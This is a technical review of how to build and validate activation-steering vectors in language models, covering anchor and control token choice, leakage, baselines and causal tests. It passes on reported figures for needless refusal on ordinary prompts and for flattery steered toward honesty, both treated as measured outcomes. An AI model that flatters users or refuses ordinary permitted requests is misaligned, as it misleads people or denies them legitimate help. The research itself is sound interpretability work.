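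In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the token positions used to compute a backtracking vector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They generated reasoning for 300 prompts, had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack, and computed difference-of-means vectors at layer 10 from windows of tokens at different distances from the backtracking. They added each vector at several strengths and measured the share of generated words that were "wait" or "hmm". The best window was about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the preceding sentence, and its vectors worked better than those read at the backtracking itself.

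Ward and colleagues conclude that the earlier position captures something that contributes to the decision to backtrack. The earlier window may also work better for a simpler reason. Backtracking often opens with the same few words, so an average taken there includes a lot of "Wait", whereas the words ten tokens earlier vary and mostly average out. A measure that counts "wait" should favour a vector for that word, but the earlier window still scored higher.

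Ward and colleagues also ran the same reasoning texts through base Llama-3.1-8B, from which the reasoning model was made, and computed a second vector that had a cosine of about 0.74 with the first. Both vectors caused backtracking to a similar degree in the reasoning model and worked best around layer 10 of 32, but neither caused it in the base model. So the base model already represents something about these passages that the reasoning model has learned to act on, perhaps that an argument has gone wrong, although Ward and colleagues don't identify it. The result also makes it less of a concern to use text the model didn't write, because the base model's activations before the backtracking points gave a working vector even though that model would not have backtracked there.

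Several checks support the result:

- The base-derived vector had a much larger effect than the overall mean activation, random noise, an amplified copy of the activation itself, or vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. Noise did have some effect, which is unexplained.
- At layer 10, the base-derived vector did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, and they steered less well.

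However, the direction was a poor detector of backtracking. It was present in much of the text, and backtracking also occurred without it, so it is probably one of several causes. The word count is also a rough measure. By GPT-4o's labels, 63% of the sentences that the keyword flagged without steering were backtracking, but only 48% were at the highest steering strength checked. Some of the measured increase is therefore extra "waits" with no change of approach, although Ward and colleagues judged about 83% of flagged sentences to be genuine. All of these results come from one reasoning model.

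### The token before the verb

The same timing is easier to see with grammar, because tense appears at an exact place. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered tense (past, present, future) and aspect (for example, whether an action is completed or ongoing) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed their vectors with a form of discriminant analysis, not differences of means, using the summed activations of all tokens in each sentence. This sum classified sentences more accurately than the final token alone.

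When the models wrote a sentence of their own choosing, steering produced usable text with the intended tense in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen, and with the intended aspect in 66% and 51%. When the models had to copy or transform a given sentence, which works against the steering, success ranged from 18% to 73%.

Klerings and colleagues then varied where they added the vector, in a small case study of three examples per task. In one, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" and the vector was for the past tense:

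| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb ("It") | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token ("is") | It is snowing. |
| Last token at every generation step | It was a day |

Adding the vector at "is" fails because the model has already written "is", and the activation there can only affect what follows. Adding it at "It" works because the verb has not been written yet. Steering at every step also changes the tense but disrupts the sentence. The experiment confirms that the activation just before a word determines that word. It doesn't prove that "It" is the best anchor for tense, because it varied where to add a vector, not where to read one.

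### Ironic, negated and divided words

A word list is a quick way to find anchors, but it also picks up words that do not express the concept in their sentence. For example, "happy" in "she was not happy" should not be an anchor for joy. It would make a better control, since it is a joy word in a sentence that does not express joy.

Under causal attention, a token's activation can't reflect later text, so the position of the cue matters. The activation at "Great" can reflect the sarcasm in "Another flat tyre. Great.", but in "Great, another flat tyre" it is the same as in a sincere "Great, we won" with the same preceding text. If the cue comes later, the experimenter has to drop the word or read a position after the cue. Models do pick up irony when the context allows it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) ranks words and phrases by how well they match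 an activation. In pairs of conversations containing the same phrase, "humour or irony" ranked much higher where the phrase was sarcastic.

When a word spans several tokens, the first piece can be misleading. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are normally single tokens, split each in two ("airport" into "air" and "port") and tried to recover the original from the full list. Using the vector for the first piece, or the average of the vectors for both, they succeeded at most 66.8% of the time on any model. They succeeded 98.0% to 99.8% of the time using activations from a later, unrelated sentence in a prompt that had asked the model to keep the word in mind. Averaging also discards order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. The activation at the last piece avoids this because attention lets it depend on the earlier pieces in order, which makes the last piece the safer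 anchor for a divided word. It isn't always enough on its own, since changing only the last verb token in the prompt had no effect in the snow example.

A text can express a concept without naming it. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) builds vectors for 23 emotions, using 125 short stories per emotion that may not contain the emotion's name or a direct synonym. It averages from token 50 onwards to limit the influence of the prompt's format. These stories express the emotion through what people do, so there is no short list of anchors to mark. Labelled stretches of text, as in the reasoning experiments, are a compromise, since they are narrower than the whole text and don't depend on any particular word, but somebody has to decide where each one begins and ends.

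### Too few words

If every anchor for joy is either "laughed" or "delight", v also contains information about those two words' spelling, grammar and the words that usually appear near them. Only using more anchor words can average this out, because additional sentences with the same two words would still share these features.

The size of this leftover is easy to estimate. Let each word's activation be the concept plus a part of length L that belongs to that word alone, and let the parts for different words be at right angles. Averaging over K equally frequent words leaves a word-specific remainder of length

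L/√K

The word-specific part left after averaging has length 0.71L with 2 words and 0.14L with 50, where L is its length for a single word. These figures assume that the words appear equally often. If one word supplies 80% of the anchors, at least 0.8L remains no matter how many other words there are. Averaging within each word first, and then across words, prevents this. Real words for joy also share things besides joy, such as being common in greeting cards, and averaging does not shrink those shared parts.

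Held-out words show whether v represents joy or only the anchor words. The experimenter leaves some joyful words, such as "grinned" and "elated", out of the anchor set, then compares how far their activations and those of neutral words extend along v. If the anchors "laughed" and "delight" score high and the held-out words do not, v represents those two words rather than joy. The same check works on steered text, which should contain more joyful words that were never anchors.

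Passing this test still doesn't prove that v represents more than vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to identify the emotions of stories that were not allowed to name them, using static word vectors, which give each word one vector whatever its context. On topics absent from the training data, averages of these vectors separated each of twelve emotions from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, against 8.3% for random guessing. Directions from a language model's activations did better, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, but much of the signal was already in the words. "Grinned" and "laughed" appear in similar contexts, so a held-out word may score well by association alone. Static vectors can't explain steering results this way, because they have no computation to intervene in.

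## Control tokens from the same sentences

The controls for a joy vector could come from other texts, a list of neutral words or sentences about grief. Taking them from the anchors' own sentences puts whatever each sentence contributes as a whole, such as a football topic or a formal style, on both sides of the subtraction. The argument that this isolates the concept has four premises:

1. All tokens of a sentence carry the same sentence component.
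2. Each sentence has the same weight in the anchor mean as in the control mean.
3. The controls do not carry the concept.
4. Anchors and controls are otherwise alike on average.

If all four premises hold, then under the additive model v equals c̄₊, the average concept component at the anchors, plus noise. The experimenter can make the second premise true by calculation. The other three hold only approximately, and making one more accurate can make another less accurate.

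### How evenly tokens share the sentence component

An experimenter can check the first premise by measuring whether tokens from the same sentence have more similar activations than tokens from different sentences. The raw cosine is unreliable because all the activations in a layer may point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a layer where any two words have an average cosine of 0.99, so a cosine of 0.95 would mean that two activations are unusually different. The paper therefore subtracts the average cosine for randomly chosen words from different contexts, and only the excess is evidence of a shared sentence component.

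Even where the component exists, some tokens carry more of it than others. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) measured how much of the preceding text a single token carries by combining its activations from all layers into one vector and training a copy of the model to rebuild the text from that vector. On fragments of Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions in every model examined, and nouns were among the worst. The score reflects any information about the earlier text, including its exact wording, so it is only a rough guide to how tokens share a topic.

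If the anchors are nouns and the controls are words like "the", then, the sentence component may not cancel. Suppose the anchors carry a share a of it and the controls a share b. With s̄ for the average sentence component over the whole set of sentences, v keeps

(a − b) s̄

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, v contains −0.3 s̄. If the sentences are about football, adding v would then push the text slightly away from football. Using nouns as controls for nouns brings a and b closer together. Varied sentences also help, since s̄ is small when the topics average out. Same-sentence controls reduce the need for varied topics but don't remove it.

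The shares also depend on word order. Because attention is causal, a control token near the start of a sentence carries less information about the sentence's topic than an anchor token near the end.

The first premise also limits which concepts the method can steer. Every token of a French sentence belongs to French text, so controls from that sentence would cancel most of what makes the activations French. In general, if a concept adds g to every token of a sentence and also adds l to the anchors, v contains l but not g. Language and formality mostly add g. Joy probably adds both, so a same-sentence vector may represent joyful words better than a joyful mood.

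### How much each sentence should count

Pooling all the tokens breaks the second premise when sentences contain different proportions of anchors and controls, as in the earlier example of sentences P and Q. Subtracting within each sentence first restores it. If dₛ is the anchor mean minus the control mean in sentence s, its sentence component is zero (given the first premise), and so is that of any weighted average

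v = Σ wₛ dₛ, where the weights wₛ add up to 1.

The experimenter can choose unequal weights to reduce noise. Suppose the noise is independent from token to token and has variance σ² in each dimension. If a sentence has a anchors and b controls, dₛ has variance σ²(1/a + 1/b) in each dimension, and v is least noisy when each sentence's weight is proportional to ab/(a + b). A sentence with four anchors and four controls would then count four times as much as a sentence with one of each.

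Besides affecting noise, a large weight on a sentence with four joy words could tilt v towards an unusually effusive kind of joy. Equal weights are a reasonable default. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* similarly combines reviews, tweets or symptom descriptions from several groups with equal weight on each group and on the two sides of the contrast within it.

### When the concept leaks into the controls

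Any token after an anchor can attend to it and pick up some of the concept. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that models store sentiment this way on tokens that have none of their own. One test gave Pythia-2.8b stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict how one of them feels. The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

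Tigges and colleagues replaced the information that attention reads from each token with the information from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention pattern fixed, so the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the information at the phrases that stated a preference about parties, but not at the commas after them, reduced the gap by 38%. Replacing it only at the commas reduced the gap by nearly as much, 37%.

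The effect grew with distance. In a version with full stops instead of commas, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase. Neutral nouns can pick up sentiment too. In the prompt "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 small stored part of the sentiment at the second "movie". A noun after the anchor is therefore a risky control, especially if it refers to the same thing.

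Leakage makes v shorter. Suppose the anchors carry 2 units of joy and the controls have absorbed 0.5. The concept part of v is then 1.5 instead of 2, so the same steering strength α has three-quarters of the effect. Rescaling v to length one would hide this loss, but mean-shift steering keeps the original length, so the loss remains. If v also has a component of 0.5 at right angles to the concept, leakage lowers its cosine with the concept from 0.97 to 0.95.

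This calculation assumes that the controls absorb joy along the same direction in which the anchors express it. If the absorbed part had a different direction, subtracting it would also change v's direction. Another experiment by Tigges and colleagues suggests that the directions are roughly the same for sentiment. They chose film reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction, which they had found with adjectives, from the activation at every comma. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points, so most of what the model used from the commas in this task lay along the adjectives' direction.

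The amount of leakage varies between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero. In a second test, they zeroed all the others instead. The punctuation was both necessary (the first edit ruined the answers) and sufficient (the second left them intact) in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

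But necessity is too strict a test for choosing controls, because a comma that duplicates information from elsewhere isn't necessary to the model but still contaminates the control mean. Gemma's punctuation was sufficient in three layers. However, the question mark in the example is the last token, where a model normally produces its answer, so any symbol there would probably hold the relevant information.

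Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem with a more specific test. They replaced the activation at only the first full stop with one from another puzzle and checked whether the model's answers followed the new puzzle. DeepSeek's answers did so about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 and was barely present in Gemma. The same token may therefore be a clean control at one layer but not at the next.

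Leakage takes some layers to build up. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reads each concept at its own tokens because, in early layers, the model has not yet passed the information to other positions. Control tokens that come after the concept should therefore also be cleanest in early layers, but steering tends to work best in the middle layers, where leakage has had more time to build up.

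Controls that come before the first anchor avoid the problem if the text before them is also free of the concept. But their activations can still contain a prediction of the anchor, so "then" is a bad control in the example sentence. How early that prediction appears depends on the concept. For backtracking in a reasoning model, the best anchors came from well before the behaviour began, so controls taken from those earlier tokens would have cancelled much of the signal. "Closed" and "folder" are safer controls for joy, since nothing up to that point suggests that Ines is about to laugh.

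### Correcting for position

Using only earlier controls creates a new mismatch, in token position. If each word is one token and the comma is another, the anchors in the example are tokens 8 and 10 and the controls are tokens 2 and 5. The anchors come 5.5 positions later on average, and v includes any effect of that gap on the activations. Adding more sentences won't remove this effect, because the anchors come later on average in every sentence.

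Neutral sentences can correct for the effect of position. In sentences without joy, the experimenter marks earlier and later words with the same gap in position as the controls and anchors, and ideally the same word classes. The experimenter then subtracts the later-minus-earlier difference in these sentences from the anchor-minus-control difference in the joyful ones. If the joyful sentences give 2 units of joy and 0.5 of position, and the neutral ones give 0 and 0.5, the result is 2 units of joy and none of position. Economists call this a difference in differences. The subtraction makes v noisier because the second difference adds its own noise.

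When the neutral sentence has the same opening, something odd happens. Take this pair:

> Ines closed the grey folder, then **laughed** with **delight**.
>
> Ines closed the grey folder, then *travelled* with *luggage*.

Under causal attention, the activations at "closed" and "folder" are identical in the two sentences, so they cancel out, leaving the mean for "laughed" and "delight" minus the mean for "travelled" and "luggage". The same-sentence controls therefore have no effect, and the method becomes a comparison of paired texts, like Contrastive Activation Addition. Such controls are unnecessary when an experimenter can write these pairs. They are useful for text that wasn't written in pairs, where each joyful sentence has its own topic and no matching neutral sentence.

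### Matching the words

"Delight" and "folder" are both nouns, but they are different words, and a token's identity affects its activation. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran 1,024 passages through each of six models and tracked the last token's activation across layers. From the first layer they measured, this activation was closer to its own final state than to the average final state of the other passages. The gap shrank when they compared only passages ending in the same token, so part of it came from the token itself.

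Mudarisov and colleagues also left out comparisons between passages from the same document, and almost nothing changed. Each passage had 1,023 others to compare with, and probably only a few came from its own document, so leaving them out could hardly have changed the average. The result is therefore weak evidence that shared topic has little effect on activations.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained directions that separate true statements from false ones, using prompts that ended in either a colon or a full stop. The two endings gave similar directions, especially in later layers. Within each comparison, the true and false statements ended in the same token, so the token's effect cancelled out. The experiment therefore supports reading a concept at any of several tokens, but it doesn't show that a full stop would be a good control for a colon.

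Two different words in a sentence can't match in identity, so identity has to average out over many words. The controls leave a word-specific remainder just as the anchors do. If L is again the length of the part that belongs to one word alone, then under the same assumptions as before, K₊ anchor words and K₋ control words leave a remainder in v of length

L √(1/K₊ + 1/K₋)

Fifty anchor words and fifty control words leave 0.2L. Keeping the same number of anchor words but using only "the" and "and" as controls raises this to 0.72L, which loses most of the benefit of a long list of joy words.

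Frequency, length and word class don't average out in this way, because they can differ systematically between the two sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) has a matching procedure that could be adapted, which it used to test whether a classifier had really learned the meaning of word categories. For each category, the procedure draws a comparison set of tokens with similar frequency, number of characters and vector length. It also matches tokens on whether they begin with a space and what kind of characters they contain, such as lowercase letters, digits or punctuation. When no token meets all these criteria, the procedure relaxes them.

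For steering, the list should also include part of speech, since lowercase words can be nouns or verbs. A single sentence rarely offers much choice. The example sentence has only one past-tense verb, "closed", and one common noun, "folder", before "laughed". Requiring an exact match on frequency as well would rule out most sentences, but the two sets only need to match on average.

Apart from what it absorbs, punctuation can distort the control mean, because even a few very large activations can shift it. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues, who found such activations at separators, full stops and line breaks. If one control in a hundred is a full stop with a value of 200 in some dimension where all other tokens are near zero, the control mean moves by 2 in that dimension. If the concept part of v is also 2, the cosine between v and the concept drops to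 0.71, and steering with αv would add as much of the artefact as of the concept.

### Other baselines

Most steering work takes its comparison from somewhere other than the same sentence. The usual choices remove different things:

| Comparison | What it cancels | What it can leave in v besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Average over general text | The part all activations share | Topic, style and format of the anchors' texts |
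| Neutral words in a fixed prompt | The shared part and the prompt | Features of the chosen words, emotional intensity |
| The opposite concept | The shared part and whatever both concepts have in common | The opposite concept, with a minus sign |
| Other tokens in the same sentence | The shared part and the sentence component | Differences in word, word class and position |
| The most similar token in another text | The shared part and most of the token's identity | Topic and style of the text |

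Subtracting an average over general text is called mean-centring. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary items that best matched each average. The shared part of the averages hid the differences between genres, and all three had the same top five matches: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the general average, fantasy matched words such as "enchanted" and "mystical", and science fiction matched "interstellar".

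Jorgensen and colleagues also tried to make GPT-J-6B perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by adding the average activation from examples of the task. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% with the centred one, though centring did not help at every layer. Any difference of means gets this benefit automatically, so the result supports subtracting some mean, but not specifically the mean of general text.

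A blog post by ojorgensen (2023), *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, explains what a closer comparison adds. An average over sports stories contains a sports part, a story part and the shared part:

x(sports stories) = sports + story + shared

Subtracting the general average leaves a vector that represents both sports and stories, while subtracting an average over stories of many genres leaves only sports. In GPT-2 XL, the first vector matched a mixed list of words that included "swirling", "clenched" and "flames", and the second matched "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". The post describes its evidence as anecdotal, but same-sentence controls are favoured by the same principle, that the comparison should contain everything except the concept.

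Counterbalanced subtraction subtracts an opposite concept, as in "Love" minus "Hate". ojorgensen points out that adding the result to a neutral activation adds love and subtracts hate. If hate is exactly the reverse of love, the subtraction doubles the vector's length without changing its direction, which is an advantage because the noise does not double. If it isn't, v also contains an unintended second concept.

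Jorgensen and colleagues compared the two approaches by having GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments. A mean-centred vector from a set of loving texts reduced toxicity more than "Love" minus "Hate" did. But the first vector came from a whole dataset and the second from one pair of words, so the baseline may explain little of the difference.

One advantage of using opposite words as controls, instead of neutral ones, is that the subtraction removes the emotional charge both sets share. Tigges and colleagues report a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the direction from negative to positive, then positive words are x + y and negative words are x − y. Subtracting the negative words from the positive ones leaves 2y, but subtracting neutral words leaves x + y. If joy works the same way, neutral controls such as "closed" and "folder"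 produce a vector that partly represents emotion in general, and adding it might bring in some grief along with the joy.

One remedy is to use sentences that contain both emotions, such as "Ines laughed while Tomas wept", with "wept" as the control. Putting the sad word first in half of the sentences balances the positions. Leakage between the two words only shortens v, as long as each word picks up the other's emotion along y.

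Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, combined opposite and neutral baselines for gender in eight models. They subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for female prompts and from the average for male prompts, and then took the difference. On its own, the neutral average could not have made any difference, since it cancels:

(female − neutral) − (male − neutral) = female − male

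It affects the result only because they scaled each bracket to length one before subtracting. They also gave more weight to prompts where the model was more confident of the gender.

This vector's readings correlated more strongly with the models' gender predictions than those of the plain difference of means in six of the eight models, and equally in the other two. In Qwen-7B the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.88. Cyberey and colleagues then used each vector to remove gender from the activations. The remaining bias was lower with this vector in six models, equal in one and slightly higher in one. The results don't separate the effect of the weighting from that of the scaling. They also tested only removing a component, so they may not carry over to adding a vector at its raw length.

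*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* compares opposite and neutral baselines for conceptors, which are filters that strengthen or weaken several directions at once. The filters amplified both sides of a contrast more consistently when the baseline was an opposite ("This film is wonderful" against "This film is awful") than when it was neutral ("This film lasts two hours"). That advantage matters less to someone who only wants to add joy, not subtract it.

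Neutral words are the simplest baseline when a concept has no opposite. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses this baseline, and its vectors for 500 concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.032, which suggests that little of the shared component remained. All the words appeared in the same short prompt, so there was hardly any sentence component to remove.

### Matching tokens across texts

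Same-sentence controls compare different words in the same text. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead pairs each token with the most similar one from the comparison texts, measured by cosine similarity within batches of 512 activations. The paired tokens will often be the same word or similar words, so subtracting their activations removes much of the information about the word and leaves the information about its context. This suits properties present throughout a text, such as a medical subject, which same-sentence controls would cancel out.

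When several anchors share one control, the average of the paired differences is no longer the plain difference of means, because a control that is the nearest match for ten tokens counts ten times. Searching within batches prevents a few controls from dominating. Nearest-match pairing also cancels part of the medical signal if some comparison texts happen to be slightly medical, because their tokens are the most likely matches.

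The method then breaks the paired differences down into 16 candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few of these directions. It keeps the directions that language models judge relevant and distinct. To test a vector, the experimenters used it to steer a model on 128 general instructions and had another language model describe the main new concept in each response. The score was the average cosine similarity between embeddings of those descriptions, so a high score means the vector had a similar effect across the instructions.

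For vectors built from medical questions, the plain difference-of-means vector scored 0.143 to 0.205, depending on the model and layer, while the separated directions averaged 0.329 to 0.455. The plain vector from one 7-billion-parameter model added mouse experiments, immune signalling and disease diagnosis to different answers. For vectors built from unsafe text, the separated directions scored higher in three of four settings. In the fourth, the plain vector was almost entirely about cyberattacks and scored 0.504, compared with 0.438 for the separated directions.

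These scores don't show how much the token matching contributes. The closest comparison skips the autoencoder and picks paired differences at random, then filters them the same way. Those that passed the filter scored higher than the plain difference of means in five of seven settings. However, the filter selects for consistent effects, so it alone could explain the improvement. A narrow direction is also bound to be more consistent than a broad one, but someone who wants medical text in general might prefer the broad vector.

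*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates building close comparisons. Its vectors move a model from one word to a related one, for instance from "treasury" to "bank". Each prompt asks the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The clues for "bank" might be "money, finance, teller, account", and those for "treasury" might be "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The first two clues are the same in both prompts and keep the subject fixed, much as a shared sentence does, while the last two differ. The vector is the mean difference between the two prompts' last-token activations, and it is added at its original length times α.

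GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters kept about a quarter of them:

- The first dropped lists that contained the answer or a near-synonym, used vague clues such as "thing", or differed in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o then checked whether the shared clues fitted both words and the others fitted only one.
- A classifier had to be able to tell the two sides apart from the model's activations.
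- The last filter merged near-duplicates.

The length rule matters because a systematic difference in list length would otherwise become part of v, just as position does within a sentence.

To test the vectors, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences, and GPT-4o scored each completion from 0 to 2 for how clearly it shifted towards the target word. The baseline was the difference between the two words' input embeddings, which involve no context, rescaled to the same length as the clue-based vector. These are averages over 15 target words:

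| What the sentence opening suggests | Vector from clue lists | Difference of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The target word ("bank") | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| The related word ("treasury") | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Something unrelated | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The second row is the hardest test, because steering has to change the word the model would otherwise have produced. The clue-based vector also did less damage to unrelated sentences, raising their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by 0.08, against 1.42 for the baseline. But Wang and colleagues took the baseline vector from the model's input and added it at layer 11, so it may have failed because it was added at the wrong layer, not because its comparison was poorly matched.

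A vector built against "treasury" worked less well when the model was about to write "lender". Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors from five related words, which raised the first two scores to 1.46 and 0.79. The averaged vector also scored 0.59 on related words not used to build it.

The five vectors for one target had pairwise cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Some of that spread is unavoidable. If "bank" and the five other words had activations of equal length at right angles, any two of the differences would have a cosine of 0.5, because half of each vector's squared length comes from the word being subtracted. Averaging over several comparison words preserves the target's contribution and shrinks each comparison word's, so using a variety of same-sentence controls should help too.

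Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Contrastive Activation Addition on refusal of harmful requests and honesty (correcting users instead of flattering them). On prompts that called for the behaviour, their vectors scored 1.66 for refusal and 1.54 for honesty, against 1.36 and 1.24 for Contrastive Activation Addition. On ordinary prompts, where a high score means needless refusal or disagreement, they scored 0.28 and 0.30, against 0.58 and 0.62. This comparison is fairer than the one with embeddings because both methods take differences of means inside the model. But the two methods' prompts differ in format as well as in how closely the contrasting sides match, and Wang and colleagues averaged over three contrasting behaviours for each target. Running the same pipeline with clue lists that share no words would show how much the matching contributes.

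## Testing whether the vector carries the intended concept

Good controls make it more likely that v represents joy, but they don't prove it. Someone who uses the vector may be making any of three claims about it:

1. **Detection:** activations at joyful words extend further along v than activations at other words.
2. **Steering:** adding v makes the model write more joyful text.
3. **Cause:** the text becomes more joyful because v represents joy.

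A vector can detect joy but have no effect when added, if the later layers don't use its direction. It can also appear to steer toward joy while changing something else. If exclamation marks followed most of the anchors, v would partly represent the prediction of an exclamation mark. Adding v would produce more exclamation marks, and a judge might rate the text as more joyful for that reason alone.

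### Detection without control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small chat model, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. The difference of means at the last prompt token separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But adding this vector made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of the intended effect.

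They also built a direction that favours refusal by subtracting the model's output weights for words like "The" and "Yes" from those for words like "No" and "cannot". Its cosine with the difference-of-means direction was −0.06, so the two are almost at right angles.

A small cosine does not predict that steering will fail, though. Galeone and colleagues tested a second behaviour, wrapping JSON output in code-formatting marks. One direction from the output weights detected the marks, and adding it removed them from every answer. This direction was also nearly at right angles to a difference-of-means vector for the same behaviour.

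The Norlandia vector may also represent the intended concept, that a thing is invented. At best, adding it makes the model respond to real things as it does to invented ones, and this model made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things. Asking the steered model whether a real city exists would test the vector more directly.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for inverted vectors, which consistently steer a model away from the intended concept. They computed mean differences for individual attention heads in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, for five concepts, and steered with each vector separately. They sought three inverted vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, and found them in every case. One of these, in Qwen 2.5 14B, detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding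 more of it made the answers less wealth-seeking.

These 45 vectors are evidence that inversion exists, but Torop and colleagues picked them from a much larger pool, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Another result suggests it is common enough to matter in practice. An older method steers many heads at once, all with the same sign. When Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for every head whose vector lowered the concept's reading in later heads, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

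By Belrose's theorem, adding v would have increased wealth-seeking if the model promoted it through a linear function of that head's activations and that function predicted the labels better than a constant. So either the effect isn't linear, or the function that promotes wealth-seeking doesn't predict the labels better than a constant. The experiments cover only attention heads, and inversion may be rarer in the residual stream.

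Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared several directions for one distinction. They studied conflicts between a developer's instructions (the system prompt) and a user's, for instance when one asks for JSON and the other for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B sided with the system prompt only about 10% of the time. They tried to predict the winner from the activation at the last prompt token, and then steered towards the system prompt in four of the conflicts:

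| Direction | Best accuracy at predicting the winner | Answers following the system prompt when steered |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.132 |
| Difference of means, v | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹v | 0.97 | 0.156 |
| Mean of four logistic-regression probes, one per conflict | – | 0.530 |

The direction with the best separation barely steered the model. This fits the earlier argument that Σ⁻¹v can be a poor vector to add. It is not evidence against v, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not add v.

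The accuracy of v is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which side had asked for what reached 0.80. The difference of means may therefore have captured little beyond the kind of prompt.

Even the vector that worked may not represent "follow the system prompt" in every case. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each conflict in two versions, swapping the two sides' requests. For bulleted against numbered lists, and for two ways of starting a reply, the vector helped the model follow the system prompt in both versions. For JSON and verb tense, it worked in only one version. A vector that simply favoured one format or tense would produce the same one-sided result.

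### Controls for a causal claim

No single control establishes that a vector works because of its concept. Each rules out one other explanation:

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Any push of that size has the effect | Anything systematic in v, including topic and wording |
| A rival concept's vector | Any concept's vector has the effect | Other differences between the two concepts' texts |
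| Reversed sign | The effect is damage, which either sign would cause | Anything that reverses along with the concept |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure finds an effect in any data | Real differences between the sets besides the concept |
| Removal of known lexical directions | The effect comes from those features of wording | Wording that nobody thought of |

Random vectors work as a control because, in a space with so many dimensions, they contain almost none of the concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Each random vector has to be scaled to the length of v and used with the same α, because a longer vector disturbs the model more whatever its direction.

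The comparison needs several random vectors, because random vectors differ in their effects. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used eight per model and counted an effect only if it differed from the random average by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects. Testing against zero would have been too lenient, because with enough trials even a trivial effect is statistically distinguishable from zero.

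Reversing the sign separates steering from damage. Suppose a vector changes the joy score by

f(α) = aα + bα²

where the first term is steering and the second is damage that is the same for either sign. Then

f(α) − f(−α) = 2aα

and the damage cancels. It doesn't cancel when an experimenter reports only f(α). Checking the text helps too. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, 27.6% of outputs seemed to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of all outputs were repetition loops.

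For the shuffled control, the experimenter reassigns the anchor and control labels at random within each sentence and recomputes the vector. The two random sets have nearly the same mean, so the shuffled vector is usually much shorter than v. Unless the experimenter scales it up to the length of v, the comparison may show only that shorter vectors have smaller effects.

Removing a lexical direction takes one line of algebra. If q is a unit vector for some feature of the wording, the edited vector is

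v′ = v − (v·q)q

Removing the component of v = (3, 4) along the lexical direction q = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If v steers equally well without that component, the component wasn't responsible for the steering effect. When there are several lexical directions, the experimenter first converts them to unit vectors at right angles to one another, so that no overlap is subtracted twice. Removing the same number of random directions instead shows how much of any loss in steering would have happened anyway.

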